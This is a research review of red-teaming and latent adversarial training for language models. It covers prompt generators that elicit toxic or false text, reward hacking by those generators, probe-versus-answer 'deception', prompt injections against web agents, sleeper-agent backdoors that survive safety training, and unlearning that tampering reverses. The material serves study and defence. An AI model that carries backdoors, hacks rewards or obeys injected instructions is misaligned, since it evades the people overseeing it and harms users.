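The researchers first tried the method on GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 80,000 sentences and used an existing toxicity classifier instead of human judges, which let them quantify the method's success. The classifier rated less than 1% of the original sentences as toxic, compared with an average of 31% of the outputs produced from the trained prompt generators' prompts.

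Without the reward for variety, the prompts consisted almost entirely of two repeated words and produced no toxic text. The experiment shows that the search can work, but it didn't test the most distinctive part of the method, because it used an existing classifier to determine what counted as toxic.

### CommonClaim

In the second experiment, they tried to make GPT-3-text-davinci-002, a model with 175 billion parameters, produce false statements. They asked it for facts and removed the 15% of outputs that looked least like factual claims. OpenAI's interface didn't give them access to the model's activations, so they grouped the statements with a separate text encoder.

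After reading the outputs, the researchers changed their definition of failure. They could not sensibly call many of the sentences true or false, because these were opinions, vague remarks or obscure claims. They added a third label, "neither", and decided to look only for statements that a typical adult would recognize as false.

The resulting dataset, CommonClaim, contains 20,000 statements, each with labels from two people.

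| Combined label | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True by common knowledge | 60% | Bees are important to humans and the environment |
| False by common knowledge | 22% | The child of identical twins is also a twin |
| Neither | 18% | Rainforests are amazing places |

The two people chose the same label for 60.5% of the statements. For another 27.7%, one chose "true" or "false" and the other chose "neither". For the remaining 11.7%, one chose "true" and the other "false", and the researchers counted these statements as "neither".

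These labels record what people commonly believe, which can differ from the truth. Some annotators labelled the misconception that camels store water in their humps as true. The fact that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived was labelled "neither" because too few people know it. The labels also reflect the annotators' culture. A classifier trained on them is therefore a proxy for obvious falsehood, and could miss the false claims that mislead people most easily.

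### Three sets of labels, three results

To find out whether this work was worth doing, Casper and colleagues repeated the attack with two other sets of classifiers. They trained one set on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. They trained the other on the CommonClaim statements, which ChatGPT had relabelled using the same three categories. The table shows the share of GPT-3's text that each set of classifiers labelled false.

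| Source of labels | Accuracy on false statements | Before the attack | After the attack | What the attack mostly produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 44% | 30% | 74% | Political claims resembling misinformation |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Toxic text and descriptions of violence |

The attack using CREAK was the most successful when judged by its own classifiers. But the researchers saw no tendency for its outputs to be false, and most weren't claims about the world. They concluded that the prompt writer had hacked the reward. They reached the same conclusion about the classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels.

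CREAK has no label for text that is neither true nor false, so its classifiers had to label such text as one or the other. Casper and colleagues call this a form of *choice set misspecification*, an error in the options from which a system learns what people want. The missing label can't be the whole explanation, though, because ChatGPT could choose "neither" and still matched the combined human label on only 54% of the statements. It correctly identified about a quarter of the statements that people had marked as false.

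The classifiers with the lowest accuracy gave the most useful results, but the accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because each measures agreement with a different set of labels. They also measure accuracy on ordinary statements, whereas the prompt writer searches for unusual text that the classifiers get wrong.

The success with CommonClaim is less certain than the 74% suggests. The classifiers that produced this figure also supplied the prompt writer's reward, and the paper reports no human labels for the resulting text. Many of the printed examples are too garbled to be clearly true or false. The classifiers' training data also contained hardly any politics. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. The researchers think their classifiers generalized well enough to recognize false political claims. But the classifiers may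 have been unreliable on an unfamiliar subject, and the prompt writer may have learned to exploit their errors. People would have to label the new outputs to settle the question.

### When a model's answers and its internal states disagree

Labelling would be easier if researchers could tell from a model's activations which statements it represents as true. To get an answer from a language model, researchers can *query* it, by comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", or *probe* it, by training a simple classifier on its activations to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Probes had proved slightly more accurate, and some researchers took this to mean that models "know" the truth but output something else.

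Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation against two others in *Cognitive Dissonance*. One of their example questions is whether the musician Sting is a police officer. Suppose the query gives 90% to "yes", which is wrong. If the probe gives 95% to "no", the two contradict each other with high confidence. The researchers call this *deception*, following earlier work, though they don't claim the model intends to mislead anyone. If the probe gives only 55% to "no", they call it *confabulation*, because the model has answered confidently although its activations give little support to either answer. The third explanation, *heterogeneity*, is that queries do better on some questions and probes on others.

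They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on general questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and the factual claims in CREAK. Each question had two possible answers. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, including its accuracy with the two methods combined.

| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

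Most disagreements occurred when the query or the probe was unsure. When the two disagreed on BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right nearly as often as the probe, and they rarely contradicted each other confidently. Much of the probes' advantage came from better *calibration*. If a method is well calibrated, answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

The combined method uses a weighted average,

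$$p_{\text{combined}} = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{query}},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen on 500 separate examples. If the probe gives the right answer 45% and the query gives it 90%, an equal mixture gives it 67.5% and gets the question right. The mixture beat the probe in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. If the probe had already contained everything the model could express about the truth, adding the query would not have helped.

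Only CREAK produced many cases of apparent deception, and querying the models there did little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format for each experiment and thought a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially. The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

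This is good evidence that a disagreement between a probe and an answer doesn't by itself show dishonesty. It doesn't rule out deception by later models, since the two models studied were small and old even in 2023. For a red team, a probe is another proxy for the truth, which may catch errors that a query misses but also adds its own.

### What red teaming can and can't make up for

Red teaming can reveal a behavior the designers forgot to consider if they see the model do it and recognize it as a problem. This happened on a small scale when Casper and colleagues read GPT-3's outputs and saw that they needed a third label.

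But the sample will usually miss rare failures. If one sentence in a million shows a certain problem, a sample of 80,000 has only about an 8% chance of including an example. The search for prompts doesn't make up for this, because it targets only what the classifiers already reward. The researchers also started with a general idea of the failure they were looking for, toxicity in one experiment and falsehood in the other. They left testing the method without such an idea to later work.

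More recent evidence suggests that whoever writes a red team's instructions strongly influences what it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length and how they defined harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models.

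Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. The findings about examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because both largely came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were AI systems, so human attackers might respond differently.

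A success rate measures how often attacks work, not whether they uncover something important, so the finding about definitions does not necessarily count against Casper's method, which spends most of its effort on defining the failure. The CREAK attack had the highest success rate of the three and found almost nothing the researchers wanted. Feffer and colleagues themselves conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". A red team's instructions are another incomplete objective, and a harm that nobody thought to include in them may stay hidden however many attacks the team makes.

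Casper now thinks that unforeseen failures are a small part of the danger. He told Shapira that by the end of 2023 researchers understood how to prevent several of the best-known incidents of 2025, including ChatGPT's excessive flattery of its users and praise of Hitler by xAI's chatbot Grok. He guessed that for every catastrophe that an unforeseeable mistake caused despite good practice, 10 or 100 would come from people who ignored good practice or wanted to do harm. If he is roughly right, better red teaming will prevent few disasters unless companies have to act on the results.

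One company's efforts also don't protect people from other models. Casper's example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022 after red teaming it and filtering its training data. He has found no evidence that any online community consistently used it to make fake sexual images of real people. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out in August 2022 without those precautions, and such images became easy to make.

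A company that takes red teaming seriously still has to fix the model. It can retrain the model on the prompts its red team finds, but this directly addresses only the failures the team has triggered. Latent adversarial training, which the group worked on later, perturbs the model's activations instead, so developers don't have to find the harmful prompt first.

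## Can adversarial training remove failures that nobody foresaw?

Adversarial training can remove some failures even when nobody knows which inputs would trigger them, if developers disturb the model's internal activations as well as its inputs. The first results were promising but uneven, and later tests suggest that this training often hides a capability instead of removing it. This training also can't correct a mistake in the developers' idea of good behaviour.

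### Training against the worst input

In ordinary *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs that make a model fail, train it to behave well on them, and repeat. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

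Here $x_i$ is a training input, such as a photograph, and $y_i$ is its correct output. The change to the input is $\delta_i$, and its size $\|\delta_i\|$ can be at most $\epsilon$. The function $f$ turns the input into latent activations at some layer of the network, and $g$ turns those activations into an output. The network's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the output is far from $y_i$. The maximum is taken over changes to each input and the minimum over weights, so training looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the most damaging allowed changes.

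In practice, an algorithm approximates the maximum. For a photograph, it repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and scales the change back whenever it exceeds $\epsilon$. Text is harder because a word can't change by a small amount. Developers can search through possible wordings, which is slow, or adjust the *embeddings*, the numbers that a language model first converts each word or word fragment into.

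Adversarial training can only correct the failures that its search finds. Suppose someone has planted a *backdoor* in a model, so that it behaves normally until a secret phrase appears. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more strings of 20 words or word fragments than particles in the known universe. If the search never tries the secret phrase, the backdoor never raises the loss, and training doesn't correct it.

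Adversarial training against a familiar kind of attack may still prepare a model poorly for a stronger attacker. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained an agent that operates websites to ignore *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker plants in the material an agent reads. Before this training, the agent completed 74.89% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, 48.07% against attackers the researchers had trained, and 23.00% against Kimi K3, a leading general-purpose model that was not used in the training. Three rounds of adversarial training raised the last figure to 30.72%, so some of the protection carried over to the unfamiliar attacker, but most of the drop in performance remained.

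Adversarial training can also make failures harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built by giving language models backdoors. The backdoors could survive standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would have thought the training had worked.

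### Disturbing the activations

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) moves the disturbance from the input to the activations:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The only difference in the formula is that $\delta_i$ now comes after $f$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and run some ordinary training examples through the network as far as that layer.
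2. Find the disturbance of the activations, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most.
3. Leave the disturbance in place and adjust the weights so that the output moves back towards $y_i$.
4. Repeat with new examples.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how this could remove a backdoor without the secret phrase. Suppose that a chatbot computes two activations for each request. The first measures how harmful the request is, and the second is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The chatbot refuses whenever

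$$s = \ell_1 - 3\ell_2$$

is above zero. A harmful request has $\ell_1 = 2$, so the chatbot normally scores it at 2 and refuses. With the phrase, the score is $2 - 3 = -1$, and the chatbot complies.

If no training example contains the phrase, $\ell_2$ is always 0, and ordinary training does not push the weight of $-3$ in either direction. LAT can change $\ell_2$ directly. With $\epsilon = 1$, the worst disturbance raises $\ell_2$ by about 0.95 and lowers $\ell_1$ by about 0.32, which brings the score down to $-1.16$. The chatbot now complies with a harmful request, so the loss is high, and training moves the weight of $-3$ toward zero. If that weight reaches zero, the worst disturbance can lower the score only to 1. Even though nobody has identified the phrase, the chatbot then refuses whether or not the request contains it.

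Casper and colleagues expect something similar to happen in real networks. A network's inputs vary widely, but its later layers represent them in a more compressed and abstract form. Thousands of differently worded jailbreaks might, for example, all work by making a model represent a dangerous request as harmless. Developers would have to find the wordings one by one, whereas a disturbance could produce that internal state directly. Some disturbed states correspond to no possible input, so LAT also trains a model to handle states that will never occur in use. The researchers think this wider coverage is why LAT might address failures that developers can't find. They aren't trying to protect against an attacker who can alter the network's internal state.

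Whether training removes the backdoor depends on the bound on the disturbance, however. In the toy model, training could stop when the weight on $\ell_2$ reaches $-0.5$, because the worst disturbance then leaves the score at about 0.88 and the chatbot still refuses. If the phrase set $\ell_2$ to 10 instead of 1, the score would be $2 - 5 = -3$, and the backdoor would still work. A larger $\epsilon$ would catch this backdoor, but the larger disturbances might also push the activations into states unrelated to the task. To reduce that risk, Casper and his co-authors kept every disturbed activation within the range of the undisturbed ones.

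### The first tests, in 2024

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had already used LAT in 2018 to make image classifiers resist small changes to their inputs, and Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn had discussed it in posts between 2019 and 2022. Casper and colleagues asked whether LAT would also protect against failures absent from the training. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then retrained it on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, LAT, or random disturbances of the activations. They then tested each model with the backdoor triggers and with kinds of attack that hadn't appeared in its training.

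LAT did best on images. With ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on normal pictures and robustness. The researchers summarized these trade-offs by the area under a curve. LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the picture. For backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

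On a text classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, the advantage shrank to about 1% for both unfamiliar attacks and backdoors. On the language model Llama 2 7B, LAT removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset of conversations and worse with another, though the backdoors were the same. At some settings, all three kinds of retraining entrenched a backdoor further.

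The text experiments provide less evidence about ordinary adversarial training than the image experiments do, because none of the models trained on adversarial text. The researchers had no quick way to search through wordings, so their "ordinary" version perturbed the embeddings, which are a network's first layer of activations. They were therefore comparing perturbations at the first layer with perturbations at a deeper one.

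They also chose which layer to disturb by trying several and looking for high accuracy and robustness. Developers can't choose a layer this way for a failure that nobody has seen, because they can't measure robustness to it. Casper and his co-authors acknowledge that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, and that it is harder to configure and less predictable than adversarial training. They found no principled way to choose $\epsilon$.

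### Aiming at a known behaviour

In the first version of LAT, the disturbance pushes a model away from the right answer in whatever direction raises the loss most. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead pushed it towards a particular wrong answer. Casper and Hadfield-Menell supervised this work too. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. The model minimizes

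$$-\log P(y \mid \ell + \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(\tilde{y} \mid \ell + \delta)\big),$$

where $\ell$ stands for the activations that the request produces, $\delta$ for the disturbance and $P$ for the probability the model gives to an answer. The attack algorithm chooses $\delta$ to minimize the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ exchanged.

Suppose a disturbance leaves the harmless answer at 20% probability and raises the harmful one to 70%. The model's loss is $1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81$. If training brings the probabilities to 90% and 1% under the same disturbance, the loss falls to 0.12. A model could reduce this loss by refusing everything, so the researchers added a term that rewards it for answering ordinary requests as before when no disturbance is present. They usually disturbed four layers spread through the network, which worked better than disturbing only one.

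They first tried to stop models from complying with harmful requests. The table compares three versions of Llama 3 8B: the original, one trained to refuse, and one that also received embedding-level adversarial training and targeted LAT. The attack figures cover plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
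| Average success of the six attacks | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Success of the best attack | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Training computation | none | 1 | 9 |

The combination cut the success rate of attacks by more than two-thirds compared with refusal training, but it required nine times the computation and slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. These figures don't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding training. The success rates may be too high, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. The researchers could still find prompts that worked by hand.

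The combination with LAT reduced computation most when compared with R2D2, a method that trains on adversarial text it searches for. On Llama 2 7B, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training. The combination with LAT needed 9 times as much and did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure. Aiming the disturbance at a harmful answer also helped. In the Llama 3 experiment, untargeted LAT was about as good as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against two.

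### Backdoors with unknown triggers

The second test more closely resembled an unforeseen failure. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. The models gave harmless answers until a trigger appeared, and then helped with harmful requests. The team tried to remove the backdoors without knowing the triggers and with only a vague idea of the harmful answers. For training, they used harmful text from a separate dataset.

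Preference training alone (DPO) had little effect on some of the backdoors and strengthened one. Adding LAT helped in all five models. A reward model scored the answers for safety. When the researchers supplied rough guesses at the triggers, the scores with the real trigger present ranged from $-12.7$ to 0.6 without LAT and from 0.7 to 3.8 with it. LAT still worked without the guesses, though the scores were usually somewhat lower. LAT lowered scores on the general knowledge test by a point or less in nine of ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the other.

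Sheshadri and his co-authors wrote that these results suggest LAT is a solution to the sleeper agent problem. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five small models. In the model with the lowest score, the trigger still brought the average down from 4.1 to 0.7, so that backdoor may have partly survived. The researchers also knew that the hidden behaviour was some kind of harmful compliance. If a backdoor had instead made a model subtly bias its financial advice, they might not have had a suitable harmful answer to target, and would have had to use the untargeted method.

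### Removing knowledge, or hiding it?

A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the knowledge needed to do so. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove that knowledge, so that no prompt can bring it back. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, showed how hard it is to tell whether unlearning has worked. They examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books. The model's familiarity with the books had fallen by 77% on the original measure, which looks for terms from the books when the model continues a passage.

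By other measures, the model had forgotten little. It answered trivia questions about the books almost as well as before, and did slightly better on the short-answer ones. On easy questions, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's activations as accurately as from the original model's. The model had also lost familiarity with related subjects, such as English mythology, that it was not meant to forget. The familiarity score was a poor proxy for forgetting because the training taught the model to avoid the terms the score counts.

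Sheshadri and colleagues used the same measure a few months later, though several of them had worked on the earlier study. They tested familiarity in Spanish, under a jailbreak, and with summaries or passages from the books in the prompt. LAT lowered it in every case, for example from 11.6% to 3.9% when the prompt contained a summary. Because they didn't repeat the trivia questions or look for the answers in the activations, their Harry Potter results don't show whether LAT removed the knowledge.

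Their experiments on potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity used a more direct test. After training each model to forget this knowledge, they retrained it briefly on a tiny sample of the forgotten material and measured how much of the lost performance returned. On average, models without LAT recovered 74.7% of it, and models with LAT recovered 59.9%. The researchers wrote that their results supported, but did not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the mechanisms that produce unwanted behaviour.

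### Tampering with the model

Che and colleagues, including members of the MIT group and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this more thoroughly. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of *model tampering*, which changes a model's activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. The RMU method scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, and TAR trains a model while simulating attempts to tamper with it.

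| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Quality of long answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering restored over 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that left the model useful. TAR resisted tampering, but its model could barely write fluently. Che and colleagues report reversing the unlearning within 16 steps of further training, though their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps, so some recoveries may have taken longer. Still, a single step restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

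In this experiment, RMU performed worse with LAT than without it, both before and after tampering. Sheshadri and colleagues had found the opposite with a different model, Zephyr 7B, where adding LAT reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 50.3% to 43.0% after retraining. Each figure comes from three runs, and the 7-point difference is about as large as their standard errors. Che and colleagues compared only the best version from one training run of each method. It is therefore unclear from these results whether LAT helps RMU, and the disagreement is consistent with the earlier warning that LAT is hard to configure.

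Retraining is a harsher test than LAT's designers originally had in mind, because people who can only prompt a company's chatbot can't change its weights. But retraining matters a great deal for models that anyone can download, the subject of another 2025 paper on the Algorithmic Alignment Group's list. Che and colleagues also repeated their study on models trained to refuse harmful requests, including one trained with LAT, and found all of them vulnerable to tampering.

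Tampering helped estimate how a model would fare against unfamiliar prompts. In 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own attack, which it kept secret from the researchers who had built the defences, and retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as that attack in 60 of the 65. Developers can therefore use retraining as a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover. If a little retraining can't bring a capability back, prompts probably can't either. The estimate held up for new attacks on the same knowledge but much less well for a different test of biological knowledge, and all the models came from one family.

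Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and one other method, and found that retraining on harmless data restored the harmful capabilities. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a finding that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. A single test of recovery can also mislead. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that scramble a model's representations resisted retraining on unrelated subjects better, while another family of methods resisted retraining on the forgotten subject better.

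### What has happened since

Later researchers have mostly adopted or modified LAT, and few seem to have repeated the original experiments independently. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses it as a standard baseline. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it as a ready-made component to stop models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from leaking private information. The first paper allowed disturbances of up to 6.0 and the second up to 2.0. Both figures may be right, since the models and tasks differ, but developers still have to find the right size by experiment.

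The main complaints about LAT are that it takes too many resources and has side effects. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), it needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. The work on private information used only 60 training steps, so not every application can need that many examples. The loss of usefulness depends on the settings. In Sheshadri and colleagues' work, Llama 3's general knowledge score fell by less than 3 points. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the resources needed by not updating all of a model's weights.

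A simpler variant skips the search for the worst disturbance. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains a model for only 20 steps under random disturbances of selected layers, then blends it with the original to preserve its abilities. Random disturbances worked less well than worst-case ones in the 2024 image experiments, so this variant may give up some protection for its speed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead identifies the internal signals that make a model refuse, removes them, and trains the model to refuse by some other means, so that an attacker who disables one mechanism doesn't disable them all.

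### Who says what good behaviour is?

All these methods need the correct answer $y$. With LAT, developers have less need to know which *input* causes a failure, but they still have to know what the model should have done. In the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to refuse and used its refusals as the standard of good behaviour. They took the harmful answers from another language model. If some of the requests had been legitimate, LAT would have strengthened the model's refusals of those too.

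If Alice used LAT to train her robot to follow the route that her proxy scores highest, the robot would drive into the lava even more reliably, because LAT takes the objective as given and trains the robot not to depart from it. Inverse reward design would at least leave the robot unsure about lava.

Sheshadri and colleagues accept this. They call LAT a "value-neutral technique" for aligning a system with its developer's goals, and warn against confusing such alignment with safety. A developer who wanted a model to spread propaganda could use LAT to make it resist prompts asking for balanced answers.

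Developers can list fewer cases if they describe good behaviour more broadly. *Latent Personality Alignment* trains on character traits instead of harmful requests, and claims comparable robustness with about a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) takes its statements from a psychological questionnaire. During training, a disturbance pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the model learns to resist. A trait such as honesty may well cover situations that no list of harmful requests would mention. But someone has to decide which traits are desirable, and how a model should act when honesty and kindness conflict.

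Researchers can also apply adversarial training to the proxy itself. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then trains the reward model on those answers. Adv-RM addresses overoptimization more directly than LAT does, because it looks for answers that the reward model misjudges before another model can exploit them. It still needs a way to recognize poor answers without relying on the reward model's score. If the people or programs judging the answers make the same mistake as the reward model, the search will miss it.
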